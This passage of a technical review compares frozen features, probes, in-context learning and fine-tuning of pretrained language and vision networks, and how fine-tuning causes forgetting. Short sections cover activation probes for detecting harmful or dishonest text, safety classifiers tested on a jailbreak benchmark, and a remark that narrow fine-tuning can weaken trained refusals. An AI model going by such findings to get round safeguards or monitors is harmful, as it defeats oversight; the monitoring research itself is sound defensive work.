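Using the last four layers instead of only the last one gained 1.2 points, four times the remaining 0.3-point gap to the fine-tuned model. Devlin and colleagues reported no test scores for the frozen versions and chose the settings on the development set, so that selection could have produced a difference of 0.3.

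Other studies found a similarly small gap. *Cloze-driven Pretraining of Self-attention Networks* (2019) reports named-entity test scores of 93.2 with frozen features and 93.5 with fine-tuning. For parsing sentences into grammatical phrases, the scores were 95.2 and 95.6. *FLERT* (2020), a study of named entities in four languages, also found fine-tuning better. In line with the rule about heads, it recommends a plain output layer for fine-tuning and richer inputs for freezing, namely the average of all layers plus an older type of word vector.

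### Fine-tuning runs that fail

Fine-tuning BERT on a few thousand examples had a reputation for being unreliable. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) measured the variation between runs by fine-tuning the larger BERT 2,100 times on four datasets, changing only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. The standard deviation between runs was 6 to 10 points on the three datasets with 2,500 to 8,600 examples, and 0.3 points on the fourth, which had 67,000. Some runs on the small datasets ended no better than always guessing the most common label.

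The best of 625 runs on RTE, a small language-inference dataset, scored 77.3, about 7 points above earlier published results for the same network. Much of such a gain can be luck, because RTE has only 277 validation examples and picking the highest score from so many runs partly selects for a chance fit to them.

Researchers usually blamed small datasets for failed fine-tuning runs. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) tested this by cutting three datasets to 1,000 examples each and fine-tuning 25 times on each. With the usual three passes over the data, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. With as many training steps as on the full datasets, only one of the 75 runs failed, though accuracy was still lower than with all the examples.

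In the failed runs, the training loss stayed near ln 2, the value for guessing between two answers, and the gradients reaching the lower layers almost vanished. Since these runs did not fit even their training data, overfitting did not cause the failures.

A detail in the training algorithm caused much of the trouble. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides a running average of the gradients by a running estimate of their size. Both start at zero, so the standard version multiplies step t by a correction factor:

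√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

Adam's bias-correction factor is 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. BERT's original code left it out, so the early steps were several times too large. Three passes over RTE take only about 230 steps, and without the factor every step is more than twice as large as intended. A long run on a large dataset is mostly unaffected.

In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that without the Adam optimiser's bias correction, 48% of runs on RTE scored below 55%, close to guessing. Restoring the correction greatly reduced the spread between runs. Three passes over the training data were also often too few. With 1,000 examples from MultiNLI, longer training raised accuracy from 52.2% to 67.5%, and it raised scores on six other datasets of that size by 1 to 3 points. Resetting the top layers to random values before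 fine-tuning brought similar gains, which fits the idea that those layers are the most specialised for pre-training.

None of these three studies includes a frozen baseline, but they matter for the comparison because a single fine-tuning run can fail to train and score below a probe, even when the labels would support a much better result. Wu's failed runs on infant cries look similar. The problem probably did not affect the table of seven tasks, since Mosbach and colleagues saw no instability in the smaller BERT that Peters and colleagues used.

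### Embeddings with a small classifier

In current practice, a frozen language network usually means an *embedding model*, which turns a text into one vector, with a small classifier trained on the vectors. Qu (2026), in *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, tested this with k = 2, 3, 5 or 10 labelled examples per class on four datasets: Banking77 (77 kinds of customer request), CLINC150 (150 kinds of request to an assistant), TREC (6 types of question) and AG News (4 news topics). Each figure averages ten random draws of the examples. Three simple classifiers on Banking77, with five examples per class, gave these accuracies:

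| Classifier on frozen embeddings | MiniLM (384 features) | BGE-large (1,024) | E5-Mistral (4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.7% | 85.4% | 72.0% |
| Nearest class average | 76.8% | 84.6% | 60.2% |
| Shrinkage LDA | 77.1% | 82.1% | 76.0% |

E5-Mistral, by far the largest of the three models with seven billion parameters, had the lowest probe accuracy. The classifier mattered more than the number of features. Shrinkage LDA, which gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary more, beat the probe in all 16 settings tested with E5-Mistral, while compressing the features to 1,024 left the probe at 71.9%. More labels also helped. The gap in probe accuracy between E5-Mistral and BGE-large shrank from 21.7 points with two examples per class to 4.0 with thirty. Someone who tries an embedding model with only one classifier and a few labels could easily reject a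 good model.

Qu also fine-tuned networks on the same examples. SetFit first trains MiniLM on pairs of labelled examples to place texts of the same class close together, then fits a small classifier. It beat the probe on Banking77 and CLINC150 with two examples per class but fell behind as examples were added. In the linear models, by contrast, more labels favour fine-tuning. SetFit may differ because it learns only from whether two texts share a class, which limits how much it gains from extra labels. LoRA did worse than SetFit at every k on both datasets. On TREC and AG News, which of the two fine-tuned methods did better depended on k, but the pattern on one dataset was the reverse of the other, and Qu found no explanation.

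The choice of hyperparameters mattered as much as the choice of method. An earlier version of the study had left the probe's penalty on large weights at its default, which understated the probe's accuracy by 3 to 4 points in every setting. LoRA's default hyperparameters had lowered its accuracy by more than 20 points. Either error is large enough to reverse a comparison between freezing and fine-tuning.

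#### Putting the text in a prompt before probing

How a text is presented to a frozen network can matter more than whether the network is fine-tuned. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) compares several methods on one encoder with few labelled examples. In the first column of results, the network has no trained head. It classifies by comparing its scores for words that stand for each class, after a small calibration.

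| Dataset | Label words only | Probe | Probe, text in a prompt | Full fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, text in a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.9 | 69.9 | 86.5 | 86.1 | 92.4 |
| MR (sentiment) | 90.4 | 72.5 | 84.5 | 84.4 | 89.6 |
| CR (sentiment) | 87.2 | 70.5 | 88.2 | 82.8 | 92.8 |
| MPQA (sentiment) | 82.8 | 57.5 | 76.5 | 72.2 | 84.7 |
| SUBJ (subjective or factual) | 80.7 | 90.8 | 93.1 | 93.6 | 95.2 |
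| TREC (question types) | 63.6 | 61.3 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 90.5 |
| AG News (topics) | 88.0 | 84.1 | 83.2 | 88.2 | 89.1 |

Full fine-tuning beats the ordinary probe on every dataset, by 3 to 20 points. When the probe's input text is placed in a prompt, it matches or beats ordinary fine-tuning on five of the seven datasets, though the fine-tuned scores vary a lot between runs (by 12 points on TREC). When both methods use a prompt, fine-tuning wins on every dataset, by 2 to 8 points. This is the fairest comparison in the table, and the gap is much smaller than when neither method uses a prompt.

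On two of the sentiment datasets, using the label words alone did slightly better than any trained version in the table. A network pre-trained on many reviews already separates positive from negative ones, and a few dozen labels can add noise. On TREC the same method scored only 63.6, probably because no single word captures a question type well.

#### Text from another field

Frozen embeddings can also fail when the new texts come from a different field. In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on embeddings of product and restaurant reviews, then tested it on other texts without further labels. On film reviews, it reached an F1 of 0.85 to 0.91 with every embedding model. On financial news, without extra adaptation, it scored 0.31, 0.63 and 0.42 with embedding models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Always choosing the more common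 class would score 0.38.

FinBERT, a BERT variant with 110 million parameters and further pre-training on financial text, scored 0.90. Methods that push the features of the two fields closer together raised the smallest model's score from 0.31 to as much as 0.64, but one of them lowered FinBERT's to 0.80. The ranking of the larger models is unreliable because the financial test has only 93 sentences and most figures come from one run. The gap between 0.31 and 0.90 is too large to be chance, though Tran and colleagues warn that it could partly reflect test sentences that appeared in pre-training. They did not fine-tune any backbone, so the study does not show whether fine-tuning would have closed the gap.

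### Examples in the prompt

*In-context learning* puts the labelled examples in the prompt, and the language model answers by continuing the text. No weights change, and the original output layer stays in place. The method is therefore a form of freezing, but the model still adapts to the examples because its features for a new text depend on everything before it in the prompt.

Qu compared in-context learning with SetFit and LoRA on TREC and AG News. With two or three examples per class, in-context learning outperformed both by a wide margin. With ten, at least one of the fine-tuned methods matched or beat it on each dataset. In-context learning used an instruction-following model with three billion parameters, while SetFit adapted the small MiniLM, so part of the early lead may come from the bigger model.

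In-context learning also becomes impractical with many classes. With ten examples per class, every CLINC150 prompt would need 1,500 examples, so Qu did not test the method on the two datasets with many classes. Even on TREC with five examples per class, in-context learning took about 49 seconds to classify the test set, compared with 7 for SetFit, 3 for LoRA and 0.03 for a probe on ready-made embeddings.

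Fine-tuning tends to work better when more labels are available. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), a three-billion-parameter model adapted with LoRA beat the best of four commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 with five examples in the prompt, by 3.7 and 3.3 points on two datasets. The small model had learned from a full training set, so its advantage reflects the extra labels as much as the fine-tuning. A frozen network can use extra labels too. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), a system that looks up the nearest labelled texts by their embeddings classified texts more accurately than language models given no examples.

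#### The same facts in the prompt or in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested whether a model can draw conclusions from what it has just learned, which classification scores do not show. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. Because the facts were invented, they could not have appeared in its pre-training data.

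One dataset describes fictional celebrities. For one group, the training data always puts the name before the description, and for a second group it includes both orders. The test gives the description of someone from the first group and asks for the name from four options. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, scoring well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it tended to choose names that had appeared as answers during training, whatever the question.

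The difference was smaller in other tests. On nonsense comparisons, such as one invented creature being heavier than another, in-context learning did modestly better than fine-tuning on reversed questions. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger, consistent body of knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects with made-up names. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model could also infer the answer from other facts in the set. Both methods struggled when the only known fact about a category was its parent category.

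Fine-tuning worked much better when the training data also included conclusions that follow from the original statements. Lampinen and colleagues first prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each statement and to link documents with one another, then fine-tuned on the enlarged dataset. Performance was close to that of in-context learning on the celebrity data and better in many other tests. The weakness of fine-tuning therefore comes largely from what the training examples contain. A model fine-tuned on "A is B" gets no training signal for "B is A", whereas a model with the statement in its prompt can work out the reverse when asked.

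### Learning a rule and its exceptions

People often describe fine-tuning as memorising and freezing as generalising. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) sets a task that requires both. Nine sports teams are ranked from A to I, and the training data gives results only for neighbouring teams (A beats B, B beats C and so on), with one exception. F beats D, which breaks the ranking because D beats E and E beats F. The model should memorise this loop and still infer that A beats C and that C beats G.

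Their theory concerns a linear head on fixed features. For teams j and k, the head's output takes the form

score = rⱼ − rₖ + tⱼₖ

where r is a learned rank for each team and t is a correction for one particular pair, which is zero for pairs absent from training. The ranks carry the rule and the corrections store the exceptions. The features determine how easily the head can use each part. A number α between 0 and 1 measures how far the features represent pairs rather than individual teams, and among all solutions that fit the training data, the head finds the one that minimises

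2/(1 − α) · |r|² + 1/α · |t|²

Corrections are hard to make when α is near 0. The head cannot store the exception when α is 0, and when α is 1 it stores every pair and infers nothing. At values in between, it can do both, but the loop distorts the ranks by pulling down the teams before it and pulling up those after it, so C can end up below G.

Cheng and Lippl then trained four language models with one to four billion parameters, using a linear probe, LoRA and, for the two smaller ones, full fine-tuning. In the tests with sports teams and poker hands, all three methods generally inferred the order when it had no exceptions, and the probe and full fine-tuning did better than LoRA. When the exception was included, inferences on one side of the loop, such as A beating C, stayed reliable. Accuracy on the loop itself and on pairs across it varied widely, and some models scored below the 50% expected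 from guessing. LoRA again did much worse than the other two.

So the frozen and fully fine-tuned models behaved more like each other than like the LoRA model in between. LoRA's weak result may come from its training. It had 10 passes over the data, compared with 50 for the probe and 100 for full fine-tuning, and Cheng and Lippl chose typical settings instead of searching for the best ones.

A stronger pull towards the pre-trained weights did not help the probe to generalise. As Cheng and Lippl increased the pull, accuracy on the loop fell and predictions for pairs like C and G became consistently wrong, as expected from the theory. In the linear calculations for few labels, staying near the starting point limited the damage from noise. Here the unusual label is a true exception rather than noise, and a head with little freedom to store it distorts the general rule instead.

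Memorisation can also mean that a model reproduces its training text, which is a privacy risk. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) found that LoRA memorised much less in this sense than full fine-tuning while performing well on the task.

### Probes on a model's activations

An *activation probe* is a small classifier trained on the features a language model computes, usually from a middle layer, to detect something such as a harmful request. The probe adds almost no computation when the model is already processing the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports better results from probes than from a second language model prompted to judge the same text, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

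Probes also need few positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten examples of spam emails or dishonest answers and hundreds or thousands of normal ones. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. Using all the normal examples, instead of only as many as there were positive ones, raised AUC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain nearly disappeared. Probes on larger models tended to need fewer positive examples.

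Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model. The spam probes trained on unbalanced data did not transfer clearly better to text messages. Their AUC was 0.012 higher, but they caught slightly fewer spam messages at a 1% false-alarm rate. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared several kinds of probe but no fine-tuned classifier.

Fine-tuned classifiers for a similar task show why a direct comparison should include shifted data. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) covers four networks that decide whether a prompt is safe, each with a new classification head. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between these networks and an eight-billion-parameter language model that writes out its verdict. The last column covers harmless prompts wrongly flagged, where lower is better.

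| Fine-tuned classifier | Prompts like the training data | WildJailbreak (attempts to evade safeguards) | ToxicChat (user messages) | Extra harmless prompts flagged (OR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, all weights trained | +7.8 | −8.1 | +2.2 | +24.5 |
| Encoder, LoRA | +5.8 | −13.9 | −1.1 | +35.3 |
| Decoder, all weights trained | +4.0 | −21.2 | −3.1 | +50.6 |
| Decoder, LoRA | +1.2 | −23.2 | −4.8 | +59.1 |

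Every classifier leads on familiar prompts, although only the first lead is statistically significant, and every classifier falls behind on WildJailbreak. The fully trained encoder is best on all four measures, so training more weights did not make the losses worse. The eight-billion-parameter model's advantage may be partly due to its size.

Unlike a probe, a fine-tuned classifier is also a separate network that has to process every text again.

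## Loss of abilities the pre-trained model already had

A classifier that only checks whether prompts are safe can lose every other ability without harm. But forgetting hurts performance even on a single new task if that task depends on the old abilities. For example, a robot may need what it learned in pre-training to follow an instruction about an object that appears in none of its training demonstrations.

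### Measuring the loss

The direct measure is to score the network on an old task before and after fine-tuning and subtract. This works for a network with one clear old task, such as classifying ImageNet photographs. CLIP has no such task, because it learned from captioned web images, and outsiders often cannot obtain a network's pre-training data at all. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, therefore proposed a measure of what they call *concept forgetting*. They take a labelled dataset D that played no part in the fine-tuning, train one linear probe on the original features and another on the fine-tuned features, and compare the two:

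Δ(D) = probe accuracy on D after fine-tuning − probe accuracy on D before

A negative Δ means that the network has lost something useful for D, and a positive one means that fine-tuning on the other task helped.

CLIP can classify images by comparing them with class names, which needs no labels from D, but its accuracy can drop even when the image features separate the classes as well as before. If fine-tuning rotated all the image encoder's feature vectors in the same way, they would no longer line up with the features of the class names, and accuracy could collapse. A newly trained probe would score the same as before, because it would learn to classify the rotated features.

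The direct score measures the performance a user of the fine-tuned network would get. The probe measures how much information the features still hold. Because it trains on labels from D, it corrects losses that a user without labels could not. A large drop in the direct score with little change in the probe's accuracy suggests that the network has kept the information but no longer uses it.

Either measure can mislead if the test does not run the altered network. Gandhi and Gandhi (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting*, adapted a small object detector, YOLOv8n, to find six kinds of fruit. Training more layers raised its fruit score from 0.675 to 0.773, and they report no forgetting on COCO, its original task. However, the COCO score was 0.367 whether they trained only the head or more than half of the layers, and networks with different weights rarely have scores that match to three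 digits. They tested a merged model that combined the original detector's abilities with the new ones, and the paper does not make clear which layers processed the COCO images. The result may show only that a model retains its original abilities when its original layers are kept.

### Losses in image networks

*Proxy-FDA* (Huang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) applied the probe measure to CLIP by fine-tuning the image encoder on each of ten datasets in turn and averaging the change in probe accuracy over the others. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning, which started from a head built from the class names, with LP-FT, which trains a probe before fine-tuning.

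| Dataset used for fine-tuning | Change on the other datasets, ordinary fine-tuning | Change on the other datasets, LP-FT |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | −11.1 | −8.7 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | −8.8 | −6.0 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | −5.9 | −0.9 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −5.7 | −3.8 |
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | −3.8 | −2.3 |
| DTD (textures) | −3.0 | −1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) | −1.6 | −0.8 |
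| Cars | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| ImageNet | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs) | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| **Average** | −4.4 | −2.6 |

The losses are largest after fine-tuning on the narrowest datasets. A network that learns to read digits can discard colour, texture and background without raising its training error, whereas distinguishing ImageNet's 1,000 classes requires most of those features. Dataset size explains less, since ImageNet is by far the largest of the ten datasets and fine-tuning on it caused one of the smallest losses.

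LP-FT reduced forgetting on every dataset but did not prevent it. Its accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks averaged 91.6%, against 91.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, though on textures it was 5 points lower. Huang and colleagues also found that the distance individual features moved did not always predict forgetting, since one method moved them further than another but caused less forgetting. A distance that compares whole datasets of features, including how they cluster, ranked the methods correctly.

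A network keeps losing abilities as it learns several tasks in turn. After ordinary fine-tuning on SVHN, then CIFAR-10, then aerial scenes, probe accuracy on SVHN was 90.3%, compared with 97.3% for a network fine-tuned on SVHN alone. With the cars dataset in place of CIFAR-10, SVHN accuracy was 95.9%. The cars dataset is about a sixth the size of CIFAR-10, so training on it probably involved far fewer updates.

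### Hidden facts and erased facts

If a language model stops answering a question correctly after fine-tuning, the training may have erased the answer, or the answer may still be in the weights but the model no longer produces it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that distinguishes these two cases in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They wrote biographies of invented people, with attributes such as a hometown and an employer, and split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves. People in set A had answers from one half and people in set B from the other. After a small transformer had learned both sets, they fine-tuned it only on new people whose answers came from B's half.

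Recall of set A collapsed well before the model had learned the new facts. As the model learned them, recall of A partly recovered, although nothing from A had reappeared in training, and then declined slowly. The facts that returned must have survived the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both old sets declined slowly without collapsing.

A simplified two-layer model explains the collapse. The vector for each question has a part that all questions share and a part specific to the fact, and α measures the size of the shared part. The specific parts of two facts barely overlap, so the overlap between any two questions is close to α. A gradient step on the new facts therefore also moves the internal features h of every old fact, at a rate of roughly

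dh/dt = −α · (average error gradient of the new facts)

Early in fine-tuning, the new facts all push the model towards the half of the answers that they use. Every old fact shifts in the same direction, so answers from the other half become less likely. The differences between old facts, which determine which city belongs to which person, hardly change.

Recovery depends on normalisation, a step in which a transformer rescales each feature vector to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a large shift common to all the vectors shrinks the part of each vector that distinguishes one fact from another. At first this lowers the training error, because the model has not yet learned the new people individually and the distinguishing parts of their vectors lead to wrong answers. Once it has learned them, the shift raises the error and gradient descent reverses it. In versions without normalisation,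 recall of A never came back.

Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with ordinary pre-training. They fine-tuned it on invented people paired at random with real companies, cities and languages, and tracked facts that it had already answered correctly. Recall of these old facts again collapsed, recovered and eroded. To look for the common shift, they took the change in each weight matrix from fine-tuning and subtracted its largest rank-one component, the single direction that accounts for most of the change. This largely removed the collapse, while subtracting a random rank-one matrix of the same size had no effect. Most of the old facts must still have been stored, because an edit that contains no information about them cannot recreate them.

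When the network was trained on a second set of new facts, about real products and their manufacturers, its recall of the old facts fell and never recovered during training, but the same edit restored most of them. A product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the shared direction keeps lowering the error and training never reverses it. Ordinary testing would have recorded the old facts as permanently lost, although the network had mostly just lost access to them.

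The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned those facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited one did at the same accuracy on the new ones, so the edit does more than undo the fine-tuning. Palit and colleagues used only one small pre-trained model, and their two sets of new facts differed in more ways than the one they wanted to test.

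#### How long hidden abilities last

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a suppressed ability survives. The researchers trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several equivalent expansions, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of the expansions. The models soon almost stopped producing the omitted expansions, but when one appeared earlier in a sequence, they still interpreted it correctly and predicted what came next. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

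The suppression of outputs and the loss of internal features also depended differently on the learning rate η. Adam's steps are roughly of size η whatever the size of the gradient, so a weight moves about ηt in t steps if the steps point the same way, but only about η√t if they point in random directions. A given movement therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. The suppression followed the first pattern and the feature loss the second, which suggests that the training data drives the suppression, while accumulated random noise in the updates gradually degrades the features.

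A lower learning rate should therefore produce the same new behaviour with less damage. If η is ten times smaller, suppression takes ten times as many steps, but the features last a hundred times as long. This is a reason to use small learning rates even when overfitting is not a concern, and to stop soon after the new behaviour is in place.

The same order appeared with real text. Luo and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on English and French passages and then fine-tuned it on English alone. It almost stopped generating French well before step 100, but its features still distinguished coherent French sentences from shuffled ones until after that point. When French was put back into the training data before about step 100, the model recovered it immediately, but after that its ability to relearn French dropped markedly. An English-Turkish model gave similar results. In larger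 code-writing models fine-tuned on particular formatting styles, the two stages were separate only in some cases.

Narrow fine-tuning can also weaken or change behaviour that developers have trained into a language model, such as refusing dangerous requests. Conversely, fine-tuning that stops an unwanted behaviour may leave the underlying ability intact.

### Examples in the prompt stop helping

A language model can also lose its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Developers often fine-tune a model to answer without examples, which shortens every prompt. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) analyses the side effects of this fine-tuning in a one-layer attention network that solves linear regression problems, where each prompt contains pairs of inputs and answers followed by a new input. Pre-training covers many problems, so the network learns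 to work out the current problem's weights from the examples. With no examples, it can only answer zero, the average over all problems.

Fine-tuning then adjusted all the weights on one problem, always presenting a single input without examples. The best solution stores that problem's weights in the network and answers perfectly, apart from noise. But the network never had to separate the question from examples during this training, and the part of its attention that did so disappears. Given a longer prompt, the network averages over everything in it, even on the problem used for fine-tuning. With 19 examples before the question, the question contributes only a twentieth of the output. If the noise has variance 0.1 and the true answers have variance 1, the error is 0.1 without examples and approaches 1.1 with very many, as bad as always answering zero.

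In the same paper, Lee, Sohn and Lee fine-tuned a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, without examples in the prompts. They then tested it on four subject areas, both with no examples and with seven.

| Subject area | Before, no examples | After, no examples | Before, 7 examples | After, 7 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 63.6% | 69.3% | 70.1% | 66.1% |
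| Social sciences | 70.1% | 75.2% | 75.3% | 73.3% |
| Science and mathematics | 70.7% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 66.7% |
| Other | 63.5% | 63.7% | 64.1% | 62.9% |

Including seven examples in the prompt raised humanities accuracy by 6.5 points before fine-tuning but lowered it by 3.2 points afterwards. The fine-tuned model without examples did about as well as the original with seven, so fine-tuning allowed shorter prompts but did not improve the best accuracy. Accuracy in science and mathematics, which the fine-tuning did not cover, fell by 2.4 points without examples and 5.1 points with them.

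The losses are small and the test had only 1,000 questions, so any single difference could be partly due to chance. The fine-tuning used LoRA on the attention weights, not full fine-tuning. Lee, Sohn and Lee chose the learning rate that gave the best humanities score without examples in the prompt, which may have favoured settings that lower the other scores. Training only one of the three kinds of attention matrix reduced most of the losses measured with examples in the prompt.

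### Locked images and a frozen language model

Forgetting is easiest to see in systems that add new parts to a pre-trained network and rely on its general knowledge. CLIP trains its image and text encoders from scratch. *LiT* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studied similar networks but started from a pre-trained image encoder, and compared freezing it with letting it keep learning while a text encoder learned to match it.

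Freezing the image encoder and training only the text encoder, a method called locked-image tuning, gave the best classification without labelled examples. The strongest version reached 85.2% on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for the best CLIP, although it also had a larger encoder with far more pre-training. Training the image encoder as well made the model fit the training captions better, but made its image features worse for recognising objects. Web captions are noisy and often omit what a picture shows, so training on them produced worse features for recognition than the encoder's original training had. The advantage of locking was less clear for finding the picture that fits a caption, and with very long training the unfrozen versions sometimes did better on that task.

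*Flamingo*, by Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), applied the same approach to a language model. Flamingo answers questions about pictures and videos after seeing a few examples in its prompt. It keeps a pre-trained language model frozen and inserts new layers between the existing ones to give it access to image features. The output of each new layer passes through a gate that starts at zero, so at the start of training the system behaves exactly like the original language model.

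Alayrac and colleagues tested freezing the language model in a three-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, using an overall score averaged over five benchmarks. The frozen design scored 70.7. Fine-tuning the same pre-trained language model lowered the score to 62.7, and training the language model from random weights lowered it to 57.8. Fine-tuning therefore lost more than half of the gain from pre-training the language model. Alayrac and colleagues attribute the drop to forgetting, which is plausible because Flamingo needs the language model's general knowledge and its ability to learn from examples in the prompt, the same ability that weakened in Qwen.

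### Image encoders in vision-language models

Most later systems of this kind feed image features through a small connector into a language model and train the language model as well. Researchers disagree about whether to train the image encoder too. In Flamingo, training it lowered the score by 2.6 points. Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Prismatic VLMs*, also found that training the encoder worsened results on most benchmarks, and most of all on tasks that require locating an object in the image. But Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Cambrian-1*, compared many image encoders and found that training them usually helped.

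Differences in the amount of data explain part of the disagreement. Karamcheti and colleagues trained on roughly 665,000 examples, few enough for a large encoder to lose general features while learning little. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues trained *PaliGemma* (2024) on about a billion. With that much data, training the encoder substantially improved predictions on tasks that require spatial understanding. But the amount of data doesn't explain everything, because Flamingo was also trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images and did better with a frozen encoder.

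The training procedure also matters, because a new connector starts with random weights and sends poor gradients back into the encoder, just as a random head does. Tong and colleagues trained the connector first and then unfroze the encoder. *LLaVA-OneVision* (2024) trains its encoder at a fifth of the language model's learning rate.

The third difference is what the researchers measured. Encoders such as CLIP learned from captions, which seldom state where things are, so their frozen features tend to be weak on position. Retraining them will show little gain on a benchmark of general recognition but can show a large gain on one of layout or counting. Beyer and colleagues also fine-tuned their model, PaliGemma, for each final task. After that, it made no difference whether the encoder had been frozen in the earlier training, but freezing the language model still made results clearly worse.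 Flamingo's result for the language model was the opposite, probably because PaliGemma adapts to each new task by further training and Flamingo adapts through examples in its prompt.

No study varies data, learning rate, connector training and benchmarks together, so the weight of each remains uncertain.

### Robot control

Robot models need precise positions, and there the evidence for training the image encoder is stronger. Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, taught a simulated arm 50 tasks from 50 demonstrations each, using several pre-trained image encoders. Every encoder they fine-tuned did better than its frozen version, by very unequal amounts. They report these success rates in separate sets of runs:

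| Image encoder | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer pre-trained on ImageNet labels | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| MAE (pre-trained to fill in hidden parts of images) | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| CLIP | 56.2% | 76.5% |

CLIP ranked last among the encoders when frozen and first after fine-tuning, so someone who compared only frozen encoders would have rejected it. Dong and colleagues suggest that the simulator's cartoon-like pictures are very different from the web photographs that CLIP learned from. They fine-tuned the encoder at a very low learning rate, 0.000001, to keep training stable.

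They also trained the encoder to predict the state of the scene, including the positions of objects and the angles of the robot's joints. This raised success for all five encoders they tried, for instance from 76.5% to 80.1% for CLIP, which suggests that the encoder did not learn all the physical detail the task needed from the demonstrations alone. The simulator used the same kind of scene for training and testing, so its results favoured a close fit to the training data and did not measure what the encoders had forgotten.

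Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) adapted *OpenVLA*, a vision-language model that outputs robot movements, to new tasks on a real arm. Full fine-tuning succeeded in 69.7% of attempts, and fine-tuning with a frozen image encoder in 47.0%. They suspected that the pre-trained features lacked the fine spatial detail needed for precise movements.

The language model in a robot system connects an instruction with the right object and action, and it can lose this ability while learning to move. Some robot models attach a separate action module, a smaller network that reads the language model's features and produces smooth movements. The module starts from random weights, and its gradients flow back into the language model. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) found that these gradients slowed training and made the robot more likely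 to ignore instructions.

Freezing the language model did not solve the problem, because its features, learned without robot data, were too poor for control. Driess and colleagues instead blocked the action module's gradients from reaching the language model, so the module used the language model's features without changing them. They trained the language model to predict actions written as sequences of tokens, in the same way it had been trained to predict words, and continued to train it on ordinary image and text tasks. Robots trained this way learned faster and followed instructions better than those whose language model received the action module's gradients.

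## Methods between freezing and full fine-tuning

Driess and colleagues protected a language model by blocking the gradients from a new module. Other methods limit damage to the pre-trained model without depending on the system's architecture. They update the pre-trained weights more slowly, restrict the directions in which the weights can move, average the weights with their old values after fine-tuning, or freeze a chosen subset.

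### Lower learning rates and gradual unfreezing

The simplest way to limit how far the weights move is to use a small learning rate, which can be smaller for early layers than for late ones. Howard and Ruder divided the rate by 2.6 for each layer further down, so the rate three layers below the top was about 18 times smaller. They also used *gradual unfreezing*, which trains only the last layer for one pass over the data, then adds the layer below it, and so on until every layer is training. Both techniques are meant for cases where early layers need little change, so they suit corrupted images badly, as the surgical fine-tuning results showed.

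The learning rate has a large effect on how much a network retains. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, taught 150 invented facts to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, and then measured its lowest accuracy across three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science, where guessing gives about 0.25. This accuracy was 0.577 before fine-tuning, 0.263 after full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0001, and 0.405 at half that rate. The model learned 99% of the facts at both rates, so halving the rate prevented nearly half of the loss in accuracy without reducing how much it learned.

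Accuracy on the new task is a poor guide to how much accuracy a network has lost on shifted data. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CLIP with many settings. Larger learning rates raised accuracy on the target images but could sharply lower it on shifted ones. Small changes in the settings also had a substantial effect on shifted accuracy, and target accuracy was not enough to identify the best settings.

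### A penalty for leaving the starting point

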